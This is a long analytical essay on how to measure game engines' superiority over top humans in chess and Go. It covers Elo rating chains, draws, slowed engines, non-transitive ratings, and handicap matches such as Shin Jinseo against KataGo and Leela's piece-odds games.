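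The engine would probably fail the test even if its lead were exactly 1,500 points. The human should win about three of the 17,000 games, so the engine would finish without a loss only once in 20 attempts. It would need a lead much larger than 1,500 points to have a good chance of passing.

Nobody is going to play 17,000 games against a machine. They would take more than four and a half years at ten games a day, Master's pace online, and 46 years at one serious game a day. Adams received $10,000 for his six games against Hydra, and paying a human at that rate would cost about $28 million. Ke Jie's loser's fee was $300,000 for three games, a rate that would bring the total to $1.7 billion. Players also have little interest in such matches. After Adams's defeat, the British grandmaster Nigel Short joked in an email to ChessBase about offering people $10,000 to let a machine humiliate them on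 a London stage for six days. John Nunn, another grandmaster, saw little point in further matches under the existing rules.

A match that long would also break the calculation's assumption that every game is a fresh trial between the same two players. A human would learn, tire and grow older over 17,000 games, and would lose points to illness or boredom that a fresh player might have scored. If the engine always answered the same moves in the same way, the human could also repeat a lucky win indefinitely. The engine's operators could prevent this by varying its openings at random, or by changing the program after a loss, as DeepMind did after Lee's win. But after a change to the program, the remaining games would measure a different engine.

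Accidents matter more as human points become rarer. Suppose that once in 2,000 games the engine loses because its computer crashes or its operator enters a wrong move. With these losses added to the rate that the formula predicts, an engine with a true lead of 1,500 points would appear to lead by 1,267, and an engine with a true lead of 3,000 points would appear to lead by 1,320. The measured gap between the two engines is only 53 points, rather than 1,500, because accidents account for most of the human's wins against the first engine and practically all of them against the second. Playing more games would give a more precise estimate of the accident rate without showing much more about skill.

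The historic matches also had plenty of accidents, such as Kramnik's missed checkmate and Ponomariov's lapse over en passant. These affected the overall results less because the humans regularly scored points for other reasons.

### Draws in chess

Master's result is simple to analyse because every game had a winner. In chess, a human who scores one point in 5,624 games could have one win or two draws. The difference matters in a test based on straight wins, because a single draw ends the run. If all of the human's points came from draws, the engine would fail to win twice as often as it would if they came from wins, and about 8,400 straight wins would be enough to show a lead of 1,500 points.

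The same uncertainty affects shorter runs. An engine that won 60 chess games in a row would have a lead of at least 516 points if the human's rare successes were all wins, or at least 641 if they were all draws. The 60 games could not show which assumption was right, because they would include no human wins or draws.

Humans can also aim for a draw. Kramnik drew four games against Deep Fritz in 2006 and won none. At Bilbao, Ponomariov and the program Junior reached a position so blocked that they played almost 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, according to Levy. The game ended in a draw by repetition, with Junior short of time. Searching deeper may not help much in such positions, because there may be no way to make progress.

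Under the Elo formula, the human's expected score must fall tenfold for about every 400 points the engine gains, but draws may not become rarer at that rate. If a grandmaster who played only for safety could draw one game in 50 against any engine, however strong, the grandmaster's expected score would never fall below 1%. No engine's measured lead in even games could then exceed 798 points. Engines could keep improving, as games between them would show, without increasing that lead. It is unknown whether today's best players could keep drawing a steady share of games, because there are no recent matches to test it.

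### Slowing the engine down

Organisers could weaken the engine, by giving it a slower computer or less time per move, until the human starts scoring again. Once the scores were close, the even games would measure the rating difference between the human and the weakened engine very well. A 100-game match that ended 50–50 would fix that difference to within about 70 points either way, with 95% confidence.

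The engine might have to be very slow, because even a phone can run a strong one. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while running on a mobile phone. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Shahade suggested after the Bonn match that longer time controls or longer matches might also level the chances somewhat. More thinking time could help the human avoid blunders, but the engine would get it too unless the organisers gave it only to the human.

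Researchers can measure a weakened engine, but it is a different player from the original. In DeepMind's tests of an early AlphaGo at two seconds a move, the same program's rating rose from 2,181 with one graphics processor to 3,168 with 280. A professional's even score against the one-processor version would have been very little evidence of how strong the 280-processor version was.

A slowed engine can also make different kinds of mistakes than it would at full speed. Fritz lost to Ponomariov because it could not search far enough to find the refutation of its bishop move. On a fast enough computer it would have found the refutation and probably won. A human who plays many games against a slowed engine may learn to set traps just beyond its search depth, and that skill would help much less against the engine at full speed. The slowed engine's losses would then exaggerate how well the human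 could do against the original.

The result would still measure the time handicap the engine can give. But turning it into a rating lead for the full-strength engine requires adding the points the engine gains from its normal speed, and those have to be measured in games against other engines.

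## What do published ratings of 3,600 in chess or 5,185 in Go mean?

No top human has played enough games against a modern engine to give it a rating directly, so its rating usually comes from a rating chain. Humans play an old program, the old program plays a newer one, and the newer one plays its successor. Adding the rating differences gives an estimate of the latest program's lead over humans. If a program is rated 200 points above the best humans and its successor is rated 300 points above that program, the chain puts the successor 500 points above the best humans, even though it has never played them.

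Rating software uses all the results at once to find the set of ratings that fits them best, rather than adding the links one at a time. But any comparison between a human and an engine still depends on the chain of games that connects them.

### How AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, one for three days and another, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days. The 40-day version has the rating of 5,185, which Silver and colleagues calculated from a tournament among programs at five seconds a move. The expected scores below come from the Elo formula.

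| Program | Rating | Lead over the program above it in the table | Expected score against that program | Human match used in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | – | Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 96.8% | Lee Sedol, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% | none |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 327 | 86.8% | none |

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" set the level of its rating scale by fixing AlphaGo Fan and three older programs (Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at their ratings from DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo paper. It also included the two matches against humans because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The paper doesn't explain the term, but the bias probably arises because versions of one program have similar weaknesses, so a newer version beats an older one more often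 than it would beat an unrelated player as strong as the older one.

The two formal matches had ten games, and the humans won one of them. Including Fan Hui's informal games brings the total to 15 games and three human wins. Either way, that is very little evidence for placing the programs on the human rating scale. At 95% confidence, Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss is consistent with anything from Lee being 161 points stronger than the program to his being 918 points weaker. The programs in these matches were also the two weakest versions in the table. Silver and colleagues don't list Master's 60–0 run against professionals among the results they used, and AlphaGo Zero's games were all against programs. The chart in DeepMind's announcement (2017) compares five programs and no humans.

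AlphaGo Zero also played two 100-game matches with two hours per side, using a different version in each. The three-day version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which implies a lead of at least 607 points by the method used earlier for Master's 60–0. The 40-day version, the one rated 5,185, beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points. Their tournament ratings gave a lead of 327 points, well within the sampling error of the match estimate, so the gap between these two programs looks sound at both speeds.

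The link between AlphaGo Lee and Master is much less certain, and it accounts for more than half of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Fan. With a gap of 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630, and the tournament had no player of intermediate strength to help measure the gap. If AlphaGo Lee never beat Master or AlphaGo Zero, the games set only a minimum for the gap, and the published figure depends on the rating software's assumptions. The two standard corrections for a perfect score would turn a 100–0 result into a gap of 802 or 921 points.

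The matches that link these ratings were also played under different conditions. Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Lee had two hours each, while AlphaGo Lee played Master at five seconds a move. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines, and Master ran on four in a single machine. If AlphaGo Lee lost more strength than Master at the faster speed, the difference would appear in the ratings as extra strength for Master.

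### Three chess lists

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tried for years to keep its engine ratings comparable with human ones. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, started by De Billoëz (2026), the engine tester John Kominek quotes a record of its corrections. SSDF lowered its ratings by about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000, because the top engines were rated too high compared with humans. Kominek adds that the data for these corrections were never as good as one would have liked.

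All the corrections lowered the engines' ratings, so SSDF's chain had repeatedly overstated what engines could do against people. The record shows no corrections after 2000. By SSDF's figures, which AI Impacts collected, the first engine to pass the best human was Rybka 1.2 in 2006, with 2,902 against Kasparov's 2,851. The top engine had reached 3,558 by July 2020. The highest rating any human has had is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014.

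Volunteers compile the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) from games between engines. The best way to compare these ratings with human ones may be through Rybka 2.3.2a, an engine from the 2000s. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Rybka before Komodo, describes Rybka's matches against grandmasters in another forum thread, *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?* (2021). Some were played with a pawn handicap and others from the normal position. In the normal games the grandmaster always had White, and Rybka had less time and a limited opening book. After allowing for these conditions, Kaufman put Rybka somewhat over 2,900 on FIDE's scale at tournament speed. CCRL rated it 2,961 on one processor thread and 3,017 on four, perhaps 50 points too high.

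CCRL's rapid list rated Stockfish 17.1 at about 3,600 in January 2026. If Kaufman is right about Rybka, Stockfish's rating against people would be about 3,550, but only if its lead of about 580 points over Rybka, which comes from games between engines, would be as large against people.

Starting from Pocket Fritz 4 gives a different answer. Running on a mobile phone with the engine Hiarcs 13.1, it scored 9½ out of 10 against humans, which Kaufman gives as a performance rating of 2,938. A participant in the same thread reports that CEGT, another engine list, put Stockfish 13 at 828 points above Hiarcs 13.1. Adding that gap to Pocket Fritz's rating gives Stockfish 13 a human-scale rating of 3,766, without allowing for a computer faster than a phone. Kaufman calculates that if one of Pocket Fritz's nine wins had been a draw, its performance rating would have been about 125 points lower. The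 estimate for Stockfish 13 would then be about 3,641. Kaufman takes the phone's result as a sign that engine lists are too low around the level of the top humans, but his own Rybka figures suggest that CCRL is slightly too high.

The TCEC championship has its own ratings, also from games between engines. In December 2017 it rated Stockfish at 3,226, while CCRL rated an assembly-coded version of Stockfish above 3,400. TCEC's rating was lower even though its computers were more powerful. Each list has its own zero point. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan thinks TCEC's ratings were closer to the human scale (*Truth From Zero?*, 2017), but no match against humans has settled which list was closer.

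One organisation can give the same engine two different ratings. In January 2026, Stockfish 17.1 was rated nearly 3,800 on CCRL's blitz list, 200 points more than on its rapid list. De Billoëz concluded that at least one rating must be wrong. Kominek replied that neither has to be, because the two lists are unconnected rating pools. Faster games contain more mistakes for the better engine to exploit, which widens the gaps between ratings.

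Subtracting Carlsen's record rating from these two numbers gives leads of about 720 and 920 points. Trailing by 720 points, he would score one point in every 64 games, and trailing by 920, one in every 200, a threefold difference that comes entirely from the choice of list.

### A chain that misleads

In an invented example, a grandmaster scores 25% against an old engine, so the engine's rating is 191 points higher. A new engine scores 96% against the old one, which puts it another 552 points up. Adding the two leads puts the new engine's rating 743 points above the grandmaster's, so the grandmaster should score about 14 points in 1,000 games against it.

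But suppose the old engine misjudges a certain type of blocked position, and the new engine has learned to steer towards it. In nine games out of ten it gets such a position and wins. In the tenth it scores only 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%

The grandmaster understands these blocked positions, so the new engine has only its ordinary advantage in their games. If differences in ordinary strength add up as the Elo model assumes, the new engine leads the grandmaster by 191 + 70 = 261 Elo points. The grandmaster then scores 182 points in 1,000 games instead of the 14 implied by the chain, which has overstated the margin by 482 Elo points. The chain still puts all three players in the right order, so a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct rating differences.

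A chain can also understate a lead. Suppose the old engine draws half its games against the new one and loses the rest. The new engine scores 75%, and the chain gives it a lead of 382 points over the grandmaster, who should score 10% against it. If the grandmaster can't draw the positions that the old engine draws, he or she might actually score 1%, which corresponds to a lead of 798 points.

Kominek produced a misleading chain with real engines in 2023. He began with a large tournament in which versions of Stockfish searched up to about 260,000 positions a move. Beyond that limit, each version played only against itself, with one side searching more positions than the other. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 and showed no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a neural network, levelled off at around 3,600. Kominek had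 no doubt that version 15.1 would crush Stockfish 10, although the ratings imply the opposite.

The chain also put Stockfish 10 ahead of Stockfish 11. Kominek later had them play 648 games, searching more than 500 million positions per move. Stockfish 11 won 123, drew 475 and lost 50, a lead of 39 rating points. The older versions were better at punishing weaker copies of themselves. The newer ones could always draw from some of the starting positions, which capped their measured leads. Kominek concluded that different versions should be connected by as many direct games as possible.

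### Small errors and large ones

Chance adds fairly little error to a long chain if each link has enough games. For example, if a chain had nine links in a game without draws, and the newer program scored 75% over 400 games in each, each link would show a lead of 191 points, with a sampling error of about 39 either way. The whole chain would span 1,717 points, but its error would be only about 118 points either way because independent errors partly cancel. More games would reduce it further.

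Bias in the leads doesn't cancel when they are added together. If a tenth of every lead comes from the newer program exploiting quirks of its predecessor, the total is 172 points too high, however many games the programs play. The sampling error printed next to a rating doesn't include this bias, which Kominek warns can be far larger.

The measured gap between engines also depends on the starting position. Kominek compared the ten highest-rated engines in his data with 12 others rated about 160 points lower, using a set of 324 positions in which some of the pieces behind the pawns have swapped places. The stronger group's average lead ranged from 84 to 245 points across the positions. The normal chess position was the third worst at separating the two groups, because it produces so many draws. Some testers deliberately choose unbalanced openings, which give clearer results between engines,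 but a human wouldn't start an even game from them.

Time control affects the link between engine and human ratings most of all. Stockfish has a setting that limits its strength to a chosen rating. A participant in the 2021 thread believed that the 2850 setting was about as strong as a human rated 2850 in blitz at 3'+2". Kaufman tested it over 500 blitz games against Leela Chess Zero, whose results against other engines he knew. It rated above 3,200 on CCRL's blitz scale, and he thought even that figure was too low compared with human blitz ratings. He judged the 2850 label at least 400 points too low for blitz, but possibly about right at tournament speed. An engine calibrated against humans in slow games would therefore be a poor guide to how engines compare with humans in fast ones.

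### When one number per player is not enough

Comparing players through a chain of opponents relies on the Elo model's assumption that leads add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of winning probabilities exactly only if this holds for every group of three players. They also give a real example from Go in which the assumption fails badly.

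Two of the three players are versions of AlphaGo. One used its value network, which predicts the winner, and the other used its policy network, which suggests moves. The third player, Zen, is a separate program. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the results of these three and five other versions of AlphaGo.

| Pairing | Actual score of the first player | Elo forecast | Forecast with two extra numbers per player |
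|---|---|---|---|
| Value version v policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The value version beats the policy version, the policy version beats Zen, and Zen beats the value version. Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Comparing the value version with Zen through their results against the policy version would make the value version a huge favourite, although Zen wins 60% of the games between them.

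Fitted Elo ratings reproduce each player's total score, not the score against each opponent, so a rating also depends on who else is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent a player beats can raise that player's rating. This is a practical concern because chess rating lists contain many successive versions and close relatives of the same engines.

Their alternative gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. With the ratings on a suitable scale, the lead of player 1 over player 2 becomes:

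(r₁ − r₂) + (a₁ × b₂ − b₁ × a₂)

The second bracket can make a player strong against one opponent and weak against another with the same rating. It correctly predicts all three favourites. But eight programs form only 28 pairings, and three numbers per program will fit those better than one even if some of the apparent pattern is noise.

Leads can fail to add up even without such a circle, as with the grandmaster and the two engines. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that Elo can then even rank players in the wrong order. Suppose player 1 beats both others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, player 2 has the best average score, 70% against player 1's 55%. Elo therefore rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 2 will win 61% of the games between them, but player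 1 actually wins 55%. Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with two numbers per player and report significantly better predictions on data from real games, including chess and the computer game StarCraft II.

Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, may matter more at some levels of play than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that they are common among middling players and become rare towards perfect play. Plotted with strength as height and the number of circles as width, a game has the shape of a spinning top.

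There is a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. The proof is ingenious but has little to do with serious play. Each strategy first identifies itself by the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board, then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged table.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" studied nine games and created about 1,000 players for most of them, using two search methods at different strengths. It then found the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, put the members of that mixture in the top layer, removed them and repeated the search. A large layer means that many players counter one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Layers were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top and bottom. But the Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and even there no single player was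 best.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in chess when it treats each band of ratings as one player. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Chinese chess, finds most circles among players who win between 40% and 60% of their games. But averaging the players in a band hides their individual quirks, and a rating chain links particular programs, each with its own.

These findings make chains among the strongest engines more trustworthy. They help less with the step from humans to engines, because the programs that humans last played were far weaker than today's and were closer to the wide part of the spinning top. The AlphaGo variants in Balduzzi and colleagues' circle were also incomplete versions, much weaker than the full program.

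### What chains do well

A chain can still put engines in the right order and track their progress. Kominek defends CCRL on these grounds, arguing that the ratings within each list accurately describe how the engines do against each other and were never meant to imply that a 2800 engine and a 2800 human would be evenly matched. TCEC's 2017 ratings had Stockfish, Komodo and Houdini within 34 points of each other, and CCRL also had all three close to the top. The two lists differed much more in the overall level of their ratings than in which engines they ranked as strongest.

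SSDF also kept its list continuous by playing games between old and new computers whenever it upgraded its hardware. The 656-point gap between the top engines of 2006 and 2020 is therefore good evidence of large and sustained progress. A developer can tell whether a new version is an improvement without linking its rating to human ratings. The AlphaGo chain is also reliable for comparing programs with each other, since nobody doubts that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than Master or that Master was stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

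### Under 700 points in chess, over 1,500 in Go

Soon after AlphaZero appeared, Regan used published ratings to compare programs' margins over the best humans in Go, shogi and chess. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 was more than 1,500 points above those of the best human Go players. In shogi, AlphaZero's rating was approaching 4,500, while the top human's was 2,703. In chess, its rating stayed below 3,500, less than 700 points above those of the best humans. Regan found the achievements in Go and shogi more impressive and attributed the smaller margin in chess to the frequency of draws.

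The chess figure depends on which rating list is used for Stockfish. AlphaZero's first match put it 100 points ahead of Stockfish. Adding that to TCEC's rating of 3,226 gives 3,326, which is 444 points above Carlsen's record. Using CCRL's rating of more than 3,400 gives a lead of at least 618. In Go, most of the uncertainty is in the rating gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. If that gap were 800 points instead of 1,119, AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best humans would fall from 1,500 to about 1,200. The lead in Go would still be larger than the lead in chess, but by less.

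Even with perfect chains, the two margins would not be comparable, because draws compress the Elo scale in chess. A chess engine with a 700-point lead might draw one game in 29 and win the rest, while a Go engine with a 1,500-point lead would still lose occasionally. The ratings alone therefore don't show that engines have surpassed humans by more in Go than in chess.

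## What do handicap games show?

Handicap games measure the engine's margin over a human in stones, pieces or minutes. The margin is the handicap at which the two score equally. If a player scores 30% with two stones and 70% with three, the break-even handicap is about two and a half stones. Either side can win a game near this point, so a few dozen such games can reveal more about the margin than thousands of games without a handicap, which the engine nearly always wins.

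A break-even handicap applies only to a particular human, time control and version of the engine. It also depends on how well the engine plays from a bad position, which can improve a great deal while its play in even games stays the same.

### Shin Jinseo takes two stones

South Korea's Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He started each game with two black stones, and White received only half a point of komi. According to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Shin had good reason to take the games seriously, since he earned 50 million won for each game, another 50 million for each win, and a luxury car for winning the match.

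Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by the blogger Frank Lantz, puts Black's lead from the handicap at 18 to 18.5 points. Black moves first in an even game too, so the second stone amounts to one extra move, and the missing komi is worth about half a move more. The move counts and the first and third results below come from two Segye Ilbo reports, Lee Bok-jin's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026) and Kwon Jun-young's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). Kyunghyang Shinmun is the source for the second game.

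| Date | Moves | Result | Points Shin lost from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | all of them |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo made a very unusual third move. Morse says Shin took it as an attempt to exploit him, played too defensively, and then started a fight in the centre to make up for it. Computer estimates had given Shin a 99% chance of winning, but his position began to collapse around move 70 and he was behind by move 102.

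In the second game, Shin chose a long corner sequence that professionals have studied with engines for years. It filled a large part of the board with moves he already knew and left less room for complications. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that his estimated chance of winning stayed at 99% until after move 150, then dropped to about 89% during a fight in the centre. He answered accurately and recovered. In the third game, according to Morse, Shin gave up some points to get simpler positions.

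Three games are far too few to establish that two stones is a fair handicap. Suppose Shin wins each game with the same probability p. The usual 95% range leaves out any p so low that two or more wins would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and any p so high that two or fewer wins would:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.094

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.992

The result is therefore consistent with any win rate from about 9% to 99%. If Shin had won 67 games out of 100, the range would be about 57% to 76%.

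Shin told reporters ahead of the match that, in practice games before he was invited, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. His break-even handicap was then between two and three stones. He began to win more often at two stones once he prepared seriously, so part of the margin had come from his unfamiliarity with this kind of game. He had at first thought a single win in the match would be a success.

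Other professionals need a larger handicap. KataGo won practically all of its practice games against professionals at two stones, few could compete with it at three, and some lost at four. Morse says the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90% of its online games against professionals at two stones, when each side has one minute a move. If Shin's chance in each game had been only 10%, he would have won at least two of the three about once in 36 matches. But he is much stronger than the average professional and had five hours to think.

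Fast games in April 2026 suggest an even larger margin. At an event called BlueSpot, professionals had five minutes plus three 30-second periods, and the organisers adjusted the handicap after each game. In forum user xela's (2026) tally in *Code Name*, the humans lost one game on time with three stones, won one with four, won one of three with five, and won both with six. Seven games are too few to locate a break-even point, but two losses with five stones in fast games are a much worse result for professionals than Shin's two wins with two stones in slow ones.

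### A knight, a rook or a queen

For a long time, chess engines played poorly when giving odds. In June 2008 Rybka gave a knight to John Meyer, a FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster), and lost all four games. In 2017 Komodo beat the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin 2½–1½, but it gave much smaller handicaps. Copeland's *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin* reports that Benjamin began the first game with White and four free moves already made.

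Leela Chess Zero has changed this since 2024. Its developers run several versions on the chess site Lichess, each set up to play without certain pieces, and by December 2025 these bots had played more than a million games. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman hosts the bots on his home computers, tunes their settings and writes most of the reports on them, so he is not a neutral observer, but the games are public.

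The table gives the main results. Leela started without the piece named. In queen-for-knight games, Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight.

| Human | Date | Handicap | Time control | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 3'+2" | 4½ out of 6 (75%) |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15'+10" | 3 out of 18 (17%) |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | 3'+2" | 2 out of 10 (20%) |
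| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60'+30" | 4½ out of 8 (56%) |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3'+2" | ½ out of 9 (6%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3'+2" | 2 out of 16 (13%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | mid-2025 | Rook | 3'+2" | 4½ out of 14 (32%) |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90'+30" | 9 out of 31 (29%) |
| Jeffery Xiong | early 2026 | Queen for knight | 3'+1" | 20 out of 34 (59%) |

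Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Leela's results against Navara and Liang. Each player scored 2½ points in four slower games. The blitz games favoured Leela in one match and the human in the other, though the two players had almost identical ratings. Between the matches, the developers replaced Leela's ordinary network with one trained for odds games.

The Benjamin match was the first knight-odds exhibition at a classical time control, the slow kind used in serious tournaments. Benjamin, who had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, had a FIDE rating of 2473, down from a peak of 2620. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman reports that Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. Leela took about a second a move. After the first day Kaufman raised Leela's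 limit from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000, and it scored 3–2 over the remaining five games. Kaufman admits that this could be coincidence.

The size of the handicap also depended on which knight Leela started without. It made an even score without its kingside knight but struggled without the queenside one.

The day after that match ended, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost to the same bot 8½–½ in blitz. According to Kaufman in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025), players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% against the bot in 80 games, with no wins, before Nakamura played it in May. Nakamura won his first game and planned to stop after three. He lost the next two and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but didn't get one. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some games too early because he wasn't interested in draws.

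Nakamura later played at rook odds and was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help him more (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has about one minute.

The Jerusalem event is the best test so far at a slow time control, because the players competed in person for prize money and had little opportunity to cheat. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 18 wins for Leela at rook odds, eight draws and five losses. The humans' ratings ranged from about 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Most of the humans were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. The strongest human, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), moved on to a knight-odds game and lost.

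From these games Kaufman estimates the rating a human would need to score 50% against Leela in classical chess. His estimate is about 2600 at knight odds, about 2400 at rook odds, and perhaps 2000 if Leela starts without either knight. He adds about 100 points to the knight and rook figures for a faster classical time control of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and about 100 for games in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. He bases the knight estimate mainly on Benjamin's eight games and two games in Jerusalem.

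In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela at queen-for-knight odds over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, which gave each player three minutes. Kaufman then added a second per move. Grandmasters and International Masters played more than 400 games at this slower time control, and only Xiong came out ahead. He had a blitz rating above 2700 and still lost on his first day. A second challenge began on 21 March, with Leela starting without either knight and each player having three minutes with no added time. To win it, a player had to finish ahead overall with at least ten wins. Kaufman expected that this would again take someone of about Xiong's strength, although an International Master had just beaten the bot convincingly in slower test games.

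### Networks trained to win lost positions

When an engine starts without a knight, every move loses against perfect play, so the engine has to look for moves that a human is likely to answer badly.

Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. This worked at knight odds but stopped working as more pieces were removed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network had particular trouble without bishops and evaluated positions as if the bishops were still on the board.

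The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the contempt version played its training games without a knight, against an engine that imitates strong human play. The network learned which positions such an opponent tends to misplay. This training is no longer pure self-play in AlphaZero's sense, because the network learns to exploit the mistakes of an engine that imitates humans.

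The resulting style can look odd. Lichess's *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this objectively worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that humans rarely see. The article compares this style to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is safe against everyone, but throwing paper is better against someone who always throws rock, even though another opponent could exploit it.

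Avoiding exchanges helps the side with less material against any opponent, human or computer, because, as Kaufman points out, having eight units of material against nine is better than having four against five. In his tests, the odds bots were far better than ordinary engines at beating bots trained on human games. They were also better at beating conventional engines, though probably by a smaller margin.

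Ordinary tree search causes another problem in odds games because it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. The deeper it searches, the more refutations it finds, and the fewer traps seem worth setting. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the search to prevent this. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search chooses replies in the usual way for a limited number of visits. It then chooses them at random, in fixed proportions set by each reply's share of those visits. The engine's own moves still get the full search.

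In an invented example, Leela is a rook down and has two moves. A quiet move loses slowly and has a value of −0.80. The other sets a trap, which gives +0.50 if the opponent falls for it and −0.95 if the opponent finds the one good reply. Early in the search, the good reply has 30% of the visits:

0.3 × (−0.95) + 0.7 × 0.50 = +0.07

An ordinary search eventually gives nearly all its visits to the good reply, so the trap's value falls towards −0.95 and Leela plays the quiet move. If the shares of visits stay fixed at 30% and 70%, the value remains at +0.07 and Leela sets the trap.

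Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In odds games, the ordinary search played worse when it looked at more than 800 positions, even though more computation makes an engine stronger in even games. Joshi reports that the new search raised the bots' online ratings against humans by about 150 points.

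Three comparisons suggest how much odds-specific work is worth in total. Navara's blitz score of 75% and Liang's of 20% are 432 Elo points apart. Komodo Dragon, which was not trained for odds games, won three games, drew eight and lost ten against grandmasters at knight odds, while the odds-trained Leela scored 15 out of 18 against Lenderman. These scores are 400 points apart. In Joshi's test at 20,000 positions, the difference is 447 points if the percentages count as scores. The human samples are small and the opponents differed, so the agreement is partly luck. But all three comparisons suggest a gain of several hundred points at odds, and there is no reason to think the engines' results in even games would have improved.

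A handicap result for Leela therefore measures how well it can beat people from a lost position. This skill determines the largest handicap an engine can give, but an engine that has never trained for it might give a much smaller handicap and still be just as strong in even games.

The same caution applies to KataGo, which has a handicap mode. Morse says this mode came from training games between copies that searched different numbers of positions. In this mode, KataGo plays as though its opponent searches less deeply, and so takes more risks. Morse believes the organisers turned some of these features down for the match with Shin, and that the full mode might have won the second game. KataGo also did not search during Shin's turns. The sponsors reportedly plan a match every year, and for the next one they may turn on both the full handicap mode and searching during Shin's turns. If Shin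 then needs three stones, that will not mean KataGo has become stronger in even games.

### From pieces to rating points

A handicap margin would be easy to compare with published ratings if each piece were worth a fixed number of Elo points. The Leela team proposed such a conversion in 2024. They counted a knight as 3 points of material, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9, and valued each point at roughly 70 Elo. A knight would then be worth 210 Elo and a rook 322. Playing White instead of Black would be worth about 100 Elo, more than in ordinary chess.

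Nakamura's two blitz matches are a very weak test of the conversion. His scores at knight and rook odds differ by 208 Elo. He had White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, which accounts for about 57 points of that difference if he had Black throughout at knight odds. That leaves roughly 150 points for the larger handicap, and the conversion predicts 112. The sampling error on the difference is about 260 points either way, so the closeness of these two figures is little evidence for the conversion.

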